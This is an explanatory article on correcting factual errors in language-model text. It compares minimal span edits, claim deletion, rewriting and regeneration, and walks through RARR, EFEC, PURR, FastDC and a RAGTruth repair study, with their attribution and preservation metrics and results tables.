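# Minimal Edits and Wholesale Rewriting in the Correction of Factual Errors

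## What correcting a passage can change

Factual error correction means producing a version of a text without its false statements. The text may come from a person or from a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next word and uses those predictions to generate text. The corrector is usually a language model too. It can change only the wrong words, which is a minimal edit, or it can use the original and the relevant sources to write the whole passage again, which is wholesale rewriting, or regeneration. Either method can produce a true text, but they differ in how many errors they catch and in what else they change in the passage.

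### Why generated text contains false statements

Correcting mistakes in the training text would prevent only some of a model's falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They proved that a model fresh from next-word training makes errors at a rate of at least twice its error rate on the sorting task, less two terms that are usually small. A model learns to sort spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data.

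Later training partly repairs this, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The problem has shrunk since then, but it remains. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the leading model in late 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers only 4% wrongly and declines or partially answers the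 rest.

The kind of falsehood affects how a corrector can repair it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates contradictions of known facts from fabrications. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam" is a contradiction, and changing one word corrects it. A claim that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars is a fabrication, and no source provides a correct replacement for the false word.

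Errors also often appear in the same sentence as true statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. About 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A corrector that deletes every sentence containing an error will also delete a good deal of correct information.

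### How a corrector finds the error

The usual procedure is to split the text into claims, find evidence for each, judge each claim against its evidence, and change the text where a claim fails.

The unit in the first step is the atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be checked alone. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure that Min and colleagues devised, follows the same basic method of extracting the atomic claims and then calculating the share that a reference source supports. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" plainly holds two claims, but as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, one can keep splitting until one reaches "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites counts ranging from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending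 on the splitting method. A score such as "90% of claims supported" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the text was split.

Taking a claim out of context can also change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If the sentence is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may show that he opposes regulations in another industry. The claim then looks false, and a corrector would change a sentence that had no error.

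Evidence is the source text that the corrector checks a claim against, whether retrieved by a search or supplied by the user. Min and colleagues deliberately ask whether a chosen source supports a claim, and leave aside whether the claim is true. Attribution is the share of a text that the cited evidence supports, and it can be high for a false text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that researches a passage and then revises it, gives the example of a passage that says California grows the most peaches of any American state. A search with the sentence itself found an article that agreed. A search with a neutral question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article that put South Carolina ahead.

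The verifier is the model or rule that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In RARR, it compares the answers that the passage and the evidence give to the same question. For example, one passage has a sleeper's nostrils switching every 45 minutes, while an article gives about two hours. The two texts give different answers to "how often do your nostrils switch?", so the system calls its editor. When the answers agree, it leaves the text alone. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (Huang, Chan and Ji, 2023) likewise defines the task so that a claim the evidence already supports must stay unchanged.

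### Four operations on one passage

Once the verifier has rejected a claim, the corrector must choose how much of the passage to change. Suppose an invented passage reads, "The bridge opened in 1932. It was built by a local firm and, in my view, spoiled the valley," and the records confirm the builder but give the year as 1934. The table lists four ways to correct the passage, from the smallest change to the largest. Its last column gives the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions (here of single characters) that turns one text into the other.

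| Operation | The invented passage afterwards | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a span | The bridge opened in 1934. It was built by a local firm and, in my view, spoiled the valley. | 1 |
| Delete a claim | The bridge was built by a local firm and, in my view, spoiled the valley. | 19 |
| Rewrite a claim | The bridge did not open until 1934. It was built by a local firm and, in my view, spoiled the valley. | 14 |
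| Regenerate the passage | A local firm built the bridge, which opened in 1934. | at least 40 |

Replacing a span changes only the error span, the words that make the statement false. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of proofreading for Chinese professional writing, defines correction this way. Each edit records where the wrong text starts and ends, the wrong text itself and its replacement. Where several repairs would work, the corrector should choose the smallest. If the complaint in a medical record contradicts the diagnosis, for instance, the corrector should fix the one wrong term and leave the description as it is.

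Deletion works even when nobody knows the right year, but the reader no longer learns when the bridge opened. Deleting the first sentence also leaves "It" with nothing to refer to, so the version in the table uses "The bridge" instead. This version has a larger edit distance than the rewritten claim because it removes more characters, although it changes less of the wording that remains.

Claim rewriting rewords one claim and leaves the others untouched. The version in the table has the right year, but "did not open until" suggests a delay that is not in the original. A verifier that checks the year will not detect this change. Gao and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with "John ate some of the cookies", which suggests but does not state that he left some.

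Regeneration gives the tidiest sentence of the four, and it is accurate, but it omits the author's complaint about the bridge. A careful rewriter could have kept the complaint, but regeneration puts it at risk because the model chooses every word afresh. Some systems deliberately move the text further from the original. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) gives a model the question, the old answer and a list of the answer's wrong claims, and instructs it not to copy the old answer and to remove any listed claim that the sources can neither prove nor disprove.

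Real systems make similar changes to real passages. Gao and colleagues ran three of them on a short text about an Indian pay commission. The text named the judge in charge and said the commission was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016. The report came out in 2015, and RARR changed only that year. An older editor, EFEC, cut the passage to a single sentence on when the commission began. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, replaced it with a chatty remark about minimum pay that began "I heard".

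### Meaning, stance, structure, voice and content

These examples run together several kinds of change that are worth keeping apart.

A correction has to change the meaning of a passage, or what its claims assert, at the error and nowhere else. But a corrector can replace a false claim with a true one about a different subject. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the right correction was "COVID-19 is highly contagious", and a bad one was that most infected people recover. That is true, but it was not in the evidence, and a reader could take it to mean that precautions are unnecessary.

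Stance is the writer's attitude to what the text describes, including how firmly the writer holds it. Corrections can easily lose it because checking procedures handle it poorly. The claim extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence before checking, so it would probably discard "spoiled the valley". Other procedures keep opinions but mark them as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search engine Perplexity and found that about one in six was subjective. Gao and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "I got scared watching Frozen" may need no outside evidence, since the speaker is the authority on it. In the bridge passage, the words "in my view" similarly present the judgement as the writer's own. Deleting only those words would leave a bare assertion that the bridge spoiled the valley.

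Structure covers the order of the statements and how they connect. The regenerated bridge passage puts the builder first and merges two sentences into one. These changes hardly matter there, but they would in an argument, where the reasoning depends on the order. Voice is the manner of the prose, which can shift suddenly, as LaMDA's "I heard" shows. Content is the information in the passage. EFEC's single sentence about the pay commission was accurate but dropped both the judge and the report.

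### Whose intent counts

Researchers use the term "intent preservation" to mean that a reader would agree the corrected text still says and does what the original was meant to. It is clear enough whose intention the corrector should respect when the author is human, but less obvious when the author is a model.

What a correction should preserve may depend on what the person who asked for the text wanted. If the request was "When did the bridge open?", the remark about the valley was clutter and the regenerated version is the best of the four. If a resident wanted a letter of protest to the council, the remark was the point and the year was a detail. It may also depend on what the person who will sign the text wants. A model wrote "in my view", and it is hard to say whose view that is until somebody signs the letter. The signer may well want to delete that opinion, but would presumably want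 to make the decision personally.

In most experiments, researchers can't consult either of these people, because the passages come from test questions and nobody is waiting for the reply. They instead measure the text's apparent purpose, as a reader can infer it from the passage and its prompt. Gao and colleagues told annotators to compare the type and quantity of information in two passages and ignore differences in factual detail. Two answers about funding for Britain's health service counted as very similar, although one gave the budget as £176.5 billion and the other as £118 billion. Two nearly identical sentences about the number of elected members in India's parliament counted as not at all similar, because one was about the lower house and the other about the upper.

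Ignoring factual detail makes sense here, since a correction has to be free to change facts. But a high score then shows only that the corrected passage still looks like the same sort of answer, not that the person who wanted the text would be content with it. Some passages also have no purpose worth saving. As Gao and colleagues concede, a text that is misguided from start to finish needs large changes, and a measure of preservation will give those changes a low score.

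### Three questions for every correction

The first question about any correction is which errors it removed. A small edit can improve a sentence's wording and still leave it false. Kai and colleagues found a reference answer in an older spelling dataset that changed "flexible line law" to "flexible constitution". This corrected the mistaken character but kept the claim that the United States has a flexible constitution, when scholars commonly describe it as rigid. Later statements in a passage may also depend on an earlier error, so they need checking too.

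A correction can also alter material that was already correct. This is called over-editing, and it happens even when systems are told to edit sparingly. Kai and colleagues tested the model Kimi-K2.5 with a search tool, one of their stronger set-ups. Its edits matched the reference corrections 73% of the time on paragraphs with a mixture of language and factual errors, but only 56% of the time on paragraphs where the only planted error was factual. Edit distance helps to spot over-editing, but it measures the amount of change, not its importance. For example, it takes only three character edits to change "spoiled the valley" to "spared the valley", which has a very different meaning.

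Finally, a correction can omit content that was not wrong. This damage is the hardest to detect, because a verifier reads only the text that remains. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a text with fewer facts can score higher on their measure. If the claim extractor ignores opinions, all four corrected versions of the bridge passage score 100%. If it counts the author's complaint as an unsupported claim, the one-character fix scores two out of three, while the regenerated version, which omits the complaint, scores two out of two.

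## RARR: measuring support gained against intent kept

Gao and colleagues argued in 2022 that a correction needs two scores, one for attribution (how much of the output the evidence supports) and one for how much of the original survives. They pointed out that a corrector scored only on attribution could get a perfect score by replacing the passage with the text of any web page it had found, because a page always supports itself. They built RARR to do well on both scores. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in their experiments (PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA), so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a system would edit today, but later work still uses the two scores.

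### Two earlier correctors

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two older systems, but neither was built for the same purpose. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) trained the first, EFEC, on FEVER, a collection of single-sentence claims. Annotators had made the claims by altering facts from Wikipedia, so the original fact could serve as the reference correction. Thorne and Vlachos wanted a correction to read well, be supported by the evidence and fix the actual error. For example, "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe", not "France is a republic", which is true and easy to support but doesn't correct the location.

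Human raters then judged 200 outputs from each version of the system. Given evidence selected by people, the strongest version produced a supported sentence 88.9% of the time but a satisfactory correction only 68.9%. With evidence from an automatic search, these figures fell to 64.7% and 48.9%. Some of the difference between the support and correction rates comes from claims that needed no correction, and the rest from outputs that added unrelated information. Versions that first blanked out suspicious words and then filled the gaps could change what a claim was about. For example, a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign became a claim about her date of birth.

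The other system is the revision step of LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (2022), the model drafts a reply, sends queries to a search tool, and writes a new reply from the draft and the search results. It learned to do this from crowdworkers who looked up the claims in its drafts and rewrote them. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft contained praise for her work, a preference for her later pieces, and a claim that she had inspired Miró. That claim is implausible because Miró's active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. The final reply described her life as inspiring and mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

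The false claim disappeared, but so did the preference for her later work, which needed no correction. This hardly matters in a chat, where the user never sees the draft, but it would matter a good deal to someone who had written the draft and asked to have its facts checked.

### How RARR edits a passage

RARR first prompts PaLM with the passage and six worked examples to write questions that should cover everything in the passage that needs checking. It does this three times and pools the questions, which it uses as search queries. For each query, RARR retrieves five web pages through Google Search and cuts them into overlapping four-sentence snippets. A separate relevance model then picks the best snippet as the evidence for that query.

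RARR works through the queries one at a time, always using the latest version of the passage. For each query, it first runs its verifier, the agreement check, in which PaLM writes out the answers from the passage and from the evidence before deciding whether they match.

If they don't match, a second prompt tells PaLM to name the error span before it writes the corrected passage. One worked example in this prompt is about Phoenix Mills, an Indian company that the passage dates to 1854 and the evidence to 1905. The sample answer identifies 1854 as the mistake and repeats the passage with the new year. It also repeats the next sentence, which gives the company a history of over 160 years, so the example leaves a claim that depends on the old date uncorrected.

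Naming the span first helps keep the editor close to the original, but PaLM still sometimes rewrote a passage to resemble the evidence. RARR therefore rejects any edit with an edit distance above 50 characters or above half the length of the text. The model writes out the whole passage again at each edit, as in regeneration, but the prompt and the size limit push the result towards a minimal edit.

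After processing every query, RARR selects up to five snippets that together best cover the queries. It returns them with the revised passage as an "attribution report" so readers can check the sources.

### The two scores

Call the original passage x, the revised passage y and the evidence in the report A. To measure attribution, annotators took each sentence s of the revised passage and decided whether at least one snippet fully supported it. A sentence scores 1 if so and 0 if any detail lacks support. This judgement has the name AIS, for "attributable to identified sources", and the passage's score is the average over its sentences:

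Attr_AIS(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

For quicker tests, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a model that estimates the probability, NLI(e, s), that a snippet e implies a sentence s. Each sentence takes the highest probability that any snippet gives it:

Attr_auto(y, A) = average over s in y of the maximum of NLI(e, s) over all e in A

Preservation has two parts. For intent, annotators compared the two passages, given the question or conversation that prompted them, and rated them as very similar, somewhat similar or not at all similar. The instructions give "somewhat similar" as the right rating for a pair of answers about the owner of Reading Football Club. Both name the same man, but one goes on to discuss his company and his son, while the other explains how his family made its money.

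Pres_intent is 1 if the revision receives the top rating, for completely preserving the intent, and 0 otherwise. An answer that drifted as far as the Reading one would therefore score 0, the same as an answer on an unrelated topic.

A revision can also keep the intent and still reorder or restyle the text for no reason. The second part of the score penalises this through the edit distance, Lev, measured in characters:

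Pres_Lev(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

An untouched passage scores 1, and a passage with nothing left of the original scores 0. Multiplying the two parts gives the combined preservation score:

Pres_comb(x, y) = Pres_intent(x, y) × Pres_Lev(x, y)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1_AP = 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres)

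In the passage about the Indian pay commission, the evidence supported the sentence that named the judge but not the one with the wrong year, so attribution started at 50%. RARR's correction changed one character out of 131, which raised attribution to 100% and gave a Pres_Lev of 0.99.

EFEC's single sentence also scored 100% for attribution. Attribution is averaged over the sentences that remain, so dropping the unsupported date raised the score, and dropping the well-supported mention of the judge did not lower it. EFEC's version preserves about 45% of the passage by edit distance, but the annotators judged that it had lost the intent, so its combined preservation score is zero. LaMDA's chatty remark about minimum pay scored zero for both attribution and preservation.

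### Results on three kinds of passage

The main test used 150 passages of each of three kinds. PaLM wrote answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. One chain compares the heights of Mount Wycheproof and Everest and concludes that Edmund Hillary would find Wycheproof easy to climb. LaMDA wrote the third kind, replies in conversations from QReCC. All figures in the table are percentages except the overall score in the last column.

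| Passages | System | Attribution before → after | Intent kept | Pres_Lev | Pres_comb | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
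| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC had the highest attribution on all three sets. On Natural Questions it finished at 48.3% against RARR's 43.4%, and on the other two it led by about 20 points. But it kept the intent of only 16% of the Natural Questions passages, while RARR kept 90%. The harmonic mean turns EFEC's small lead in attribution into a heavy defeat:

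RARR: 2 × 43.4 × 83.1 / (43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0

EFEC: 2 × 48.3 × 10.4 / (48.3 + 10.4) = 17.1

The combined preservation score is an average of each passage's own product, so dividing it by the intent score gives the average edit-distance preservation among passages whose intent survived. Even in those passages, EFEC's preservation is only about 65% (10.4 divided by 16.0), compared with 92% for RARR.

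Gao and colleagues also tested whether the passages were still useful for answering questions. They gave PaLM each Natural Questions passage with its question and asked it to extract a short answer. The answers were right about 5% more often after RARR's revisions than before. On StrategyQA, every system lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%. The researchers suspect this was due to misleading evidence and RARR's tendency to correct a fact without adapting the reasoning that follows from it.

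Much of RARR's restraint in editing comes from the agreement check. Without it, the editor revises the passage for every piece of evidence, relevant or not. On Natural Questions, removing the check lowered Pres_Lev from 89.6% to 82.6% and automated attribution after editing from 54.9% to 50.6%. On StrategyQA, removing it raised attribution from 45.1% to 46.9%, but preservation dropped by 6.5 points and the overall score stayed at 60.0.

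One of these needless edits was to a claim that ocean currents brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The evidence was a general statement that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species. It didn't mention the starfish or contradict the claim, but without the check, the editor replaced ocean currents with ballast water.

To see how much editing the passages needed, the researchers corrected 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged them fully attributable. Preservation was 88%, which gives an overall score of 93.6. RARR's edits were about as large, with a Pres_Lev of 89.6%, but its attribution was 43.4%. This suggests that RARR's main problem was changing the wrong words, or missing errors because it hadn't found the evidence, rather than making its edits too small.

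### How fair the contest was

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that neither system they compared with RARR was designed for this task. EFEC was trained only on single sentences, so it often compressed a whole passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences. The researchers expect it would do much better with multi-sentence training data. Its low scores therefore reflect the use of a single-sentence corrector on paragraphs and are not evidence that every trained editor must cut content.

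LaMDA was handicapped by its dialogue format, in which the user always speaks first. For the two sets without conversations, the researchers inserted an invented user message, "Tell me something interesting." A reply beginning "I heard" would be a natural answer to that. LaMDA also did its own searching, so its attribution starts from a different figure on each set, while EFEC used the evidence that RARR had found.

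The overall score also depends on which measures it combines. If it combined only attribution and intent, RARR would still lead on Natural Questions, by 58.6 to 24.0, but both systems would score 43.7 on the QReCC conversations. RARR's ten-point lead on QReCC therefore comes entirely from the penalty on edit distance. Gao and colleagues concede that preservation may deserve less weight in conversation, because many different replies would be acceptable.

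An editor that does nothing would keep 100% of every passage and leave attribution where it started. Its overall score on Natural Questions would be 52.3, less than five points below RARR's 57.0. It would score 39.4 on StrategyQA, well above EFEC and LaMDA, and 23.3 on QReCC, well below both RARR and EFEC. Because an editor can score fairly high without correcting anything, a high score isn't enough to show that a system corrects errors well. The rise in attribution matters more, and for RARR it ranged from 7 to 15 points.

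The human judgement of intent also affects the result more than the formula suggests. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) calculates the score from automated attribution and edit distance alone. By that method, EFEC scores 48.5 on Natural Questions instead of 17.1, and on QReCC it is slightly ahead of RARR, at 42.7 to 42.2. Most later comparisons rely on these automated measures, so they can miss much of the damage that the annotators found in 2022. The annotators' scores are also open to question, because after a pilot with three raters per passage, only one person rated each passage.

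### Where edit distance misleads

Because edit distance counts necessary changes too, even the hand-corrected passages lost 12 points of preservation. RARR's limit on edit size has a similar bias, since it helps preservation scores but also blocks some repairs. Gao and colleagues tried the system on PaLM's answers to ELI5, a set of questions from online forums. Some of the answers rested on a false premise and needed complete rewriting, which the limit doesn't allow. Attribution on these ELI5 answers rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%, while preservation was 97.2%. On summaries of news articles, attribution fell from 18.3% to 16.9%. The summaries often concerned little-known people, and a search could easily find somebody else with the same name.

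*MindCopilot* (2026), a work on people and language models writing together, points out that character counts also treat a corrected fact the same as a trivial change of spelling. *Excision Score* (2025) makes a related criticism of measures that compare two whole texts. If a user asks a model to replace one word in a document and the model instead replaces a different word with something irrelevant, the result is useless. But BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, can still give it a perfect score because it is nearly identical to the right answer. The paper proposes comparing only the changed regions with those in a reference revision. Gao and colleagues cannot use this method because they deliberately avoided reference revisions so that they could test any kind of passage.

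RARR's preservation score is also higher when it leaves errors in place. The editor changes a passage only when the evidence disagrees with it, so an invented claim stays if the search finds nothing relevant. Gao and colleagues admit that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute, and that some of them are hallucinations it should remove. After RARR edited the Natural Questions passages, more than half of the sentences in an average passage still lacked full support from the evidence.

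### Evidence that makes a true sentence false

One passage correctly stated that the American police drama *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR's search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcast reruns much later. Because the channels differed, the agreement check reported a disagreement, and the editor replaced NBC with MeTV but left the dates unchanged.

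This takes only four character edits, and the passage is still the same sort of answer about the same programme, so it would score very well on preservation. RARR also brought the passage closer to its evidence. But it made a true sentence false, and neither score measures truth directly. A person who knew the programme would notice the mistake at once, but an annotator following the instructions would ignore the factual difference when judging intent and check only the supplied snippets when judging attribution.

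Gao and colleagues count a sentence as attributed if any source supports it, even when another source contradicts it. They suggest that some applications need a stricter rule that also requires that no source contradict the sentence. The stricter rule could have helped here if the search had also found a page naming NBC.

The automated score can rise even when an edit makes a sentence absurd. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a passage credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence included a documented operation from 1610. Their editor changed the date to 1610 and the place to the United Kingdom but kept Sims as the surgeon, more than two centuries too early. The automated attribution score rose from 0 to 0.20.

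### From RARR to PURR

RARR was slow as well as cautious. It ran the 540-billion-parameter PaLM several times for each passage and took about 40 seconds per edit. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM could write the search queries almost as well, but when it also did the editing, automated attribution on Natural Questions was 49.9% instead of 54.9%.

Chen and colleagues got around this by training a much smaller model, PURR, to edit. It learned from about 6,000 examples. To make each one, they searched the web for evidence on a question and had GPT-3.5 summarise it accurately, then had the same model corrupt the summary by changing names, dates and quantities, or by swapping who did what. PURR learned to recover the original summary from the corrupted one and the evidence. The examples cost about $250 to generate, and the trained model took around two seconds per edit.

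PURR also gave better results than RARR. On the Natural Questions passages, PURR raised automated attribution from 44.8% to 59.8%, while RARR raised it from 44.7% to 53.8%. PURR's edits were slightly smaller, with preservation at 91.0% against 89.6%. Its overall score was higher on the other two sets as well. So a system doesn't always have to give up one score to improve the other, and much of the apparent trade-off between EFEC and RARR came from how those two systems worked. PURR's edits were probably small because each pair of texts in its training data differed only where GPT-3.5 had planted an error, and the model had to copy everything else.

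Chen and colleagues also labeled an edit "huge" if it preserved less than half of the passage, and "unnecessary" if it lowered attribution by more than 0.1 from a starting score above 0.9. EFEC made huge edits to most of the passages. RARR made far fewer, though it sometimes made unnecessary edits. PURR almost never made a huge edit and never made an unnecessary one. These results all come from automated scores, so nobody checked whether readers thought the intent had survived.

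Their study of 20 passages that still had low attribution after PURR's edits supports the suspicion that search, rather than editing, was the main obstacle. In 35% of the passages the queries had missed part of the text, and in 45% the search hadn't found the best evidence. Editing caused the failure in only 5% (one passage). Twenty cases are too few for exact percentages, but the gap between search and editing is wide.

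### The design since 2023

Later systems divide the passage more finely. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) describes ARE, which splits an answer into atomic claims and looks for evidence on each. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) says that ARE checks and edits text at a finer grain than RARR does. ARE's evaluation still measures preservation by edit distance, so it shares that metric's faults.

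RARR has become a standard baseline. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) tests it on text from GPT-3.5, Gemini and two Llama models. On one set of GPT-3.5 answers, one attribution score rose only from 0.619 to 0.645 and a second fell from 0.625 to 0.618. On another set, the first score rose from 0.539 to 0.624.

EFEC's approach has descendants too, and they have moved preservation from the evaluation into the corrector. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, blank out suspicious parts of a single claim, have a language model propose corrections from the evidence, and choose the candidate x′ with the highest score:

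F(x′) = λ × DocNLI(x′, evidence) + (1 − λ) × ROUGE-L(x, x′)

DocNLI estimates how well the evidence supports the candidate, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the candidate shares, in order, with the original claim x. The original is one of the candidates, so the system can leave the claim unchanged. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much support counts relative to closeness to the original. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to choose λ. Santra and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set of FEVER claims, which are single sentences, so a system tuned this way could have the same difficulty with paragraphs that EFEC had.

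*FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent descendant of RARR, takes advantage of how little a correction usually changes. It runs RARR's checks and edits on Qwen2.5-14B, a model far smaller than PaLM. It was designed to save time, because an editor that writes out a whole passage to change one year mostly copies text.

FastDC uses the old answer as a guess at the new one. In the paper's example, an answer gives 1997 as the year a museum opened, but the evidence gives 1998. When the editor reaches "The museum first opened", FastDC proposes the old continuation, "in 1997 and is located in". The model checks all of these words in one pass, accepts "in", and replaces 1997 with 1998. Once the new text matches the old answer again, FastDC proposes the next stretch. The model must still accept every proposed word, so FastDC changes the speed of the edit but, in principle, not its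 content.

When Li and colleagues replayed the edits, 38.3% of the editor's output for paragraph-length answers matched text proposed from the old answer, compared with 26.8% for single sentences. The difference makes sense because correcting one fact in a paragraph can leave whole sentences intact. These figures probably understate how much text survived, since FastDC can propose a continuation only after at least four tokens (words or parts of words) have matched.

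FastDC also starts the next check before the current one has finished. If the current check leads to an edit, the system discards the next check's result and reruns that check on the edited text, even when the two checks concern unrelated facts, such as the museum's opening year and its location.

Together with faster detection of doubtful answers, these methods let the system finish 1.55 times as many short answers per second as before, and 1.22 times as many long ones. Under settings that remove random numerical differences, its final answers were identical to the slower version's on every question both answered. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether those answers were correct or kept the original intent.

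## Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

RARR usually left a claim unchanged when it found no evidence for it, so many unsupported claims remained after its edits. A stricter corrector can delete such a claim, replace it with a sentence from the source, or reword it until the source supports it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tried all three on the same answers in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

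The answers come from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked as hallucinations any text that the documents contradict or don't support, so a true claim can still count as an error. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists the six models that wrote the answers. All are from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and early Mistral generation, so their mistakes may not be typical of current models.

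### Three nested repairs

A detector, which the researchers had trained from Llama-2, first read 2,700 test answers and flagged 916 as containing unsupported content. A rule-based program split these into 7,926 atomic claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, then read each claim alongside the full source and judged whether the source supported it. The researchers turned its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" into a score:

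P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

A claim that scored at least 0.50 stayed as it was. The other 3,014 went to repair.

The simplest repair deletes every unsupported claim. Substitution replaces each claim with the source fragment that overlaps most with it, or deletes the claim if the fragment fails a check. Claim rewriting uses a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries substitution, then deletion.

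The check requires that the replacement contain no number, date or name that is absent from the source, and that the verifier accept the edited text.

| Repair | Claims reworded | Claims replaced with source text | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 3,014 |
| Substitution | 0 | 766 | 2,248 |
| Claim rewriting | 913 | 459 | 1,642 |

Even the rewriting repair deleted more than half of the claims it received. The model proposed only 1,686 rewrites, and 773 of those failed the check. It also couldn't rewrite a whole answer, because every claim above the threshold stayed in place. The experiment therefore tested claim rewriting, and its results don't apply to regenerating whole answers.

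### A lost half-claim and a misplaced menu

One source said that a woman "could be sentenced to 15 years in prison". The answer said, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source didn't support the date, and the verifier gave the claim a score of 0.00. Deletion removed the whole sentence, including the correct prison term. Substitution replaced it with the source's sentence, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

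Deletion caused this loss partly because the splitting program had left two facts in one claim. If the program had put the arrest and the prison sentence in separate claims, deletion could have removed the date and kept the prison term. With finer splitting, deletion would lose less correct information, but the verifier would have more claims to misjudge.

Substitution failed in a different way on a restaurant description. The sentence "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" scored 0.01. The closest fragment the system found was about something else, and the repaired answer read, "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." Rewriting dropped the unsupported ending and kept "The ambiance is classy and casual."

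The sentence about the menu passed the check easily because it came from the source, and it counts as retained text because it is nearly as long as the sentence it replaced. But it replaces a favourable remark about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu. RARR's annotators rated whether the intent of a passage survived, so they might have caught this. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured only how many claims and characters remained, and they give this example as a reason not to treat retention as quality.

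### Fewer errors or more text

Three language models then judged the complete answers. An answer counted as hallucinatory if the judge marked even one unsupported span. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Repair | Text retained | Judged hallucinatory by Qwen-2.5-32B | By Llama-3.1-70B | By Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Deletion | 64.3 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
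| Substitution | 74.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Claim rewriting | 80.1 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

Under all three judges, deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content, followed by substitution and then rewriting. Deletion also kept the least text, and rewriting kept the most, about 16 points more than deletion. Judged hallucination was higher with rewriting than with deletion, by 10.8 points under Qwen, 5.2 under Llama and 2.7 under Gemma. The gap between substitution and rewriting is smaller, and under Llama it isn't statistically significant.

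The nested design made it almost inevitable that deletion would come first. A rewritten answer contains everything in the deleted version plus some repaired claims, so the judge has more text in which to find a fault, and one fault is enough to reject the answer. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction.

The gap varies with the task. The next table is based on Qwen's judgements, and all figures except the number of answers are percentages. Data-to-text means writing prose from structured information, such as a restaurant's listing.

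| Task | Answers | Hallucinatory before repair | After deletion | After claim rewriting | Text retained by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 578 | 96.7 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| Summarisation | 204 | 88.7 | 40.7 | 47.5 | 89.5 |
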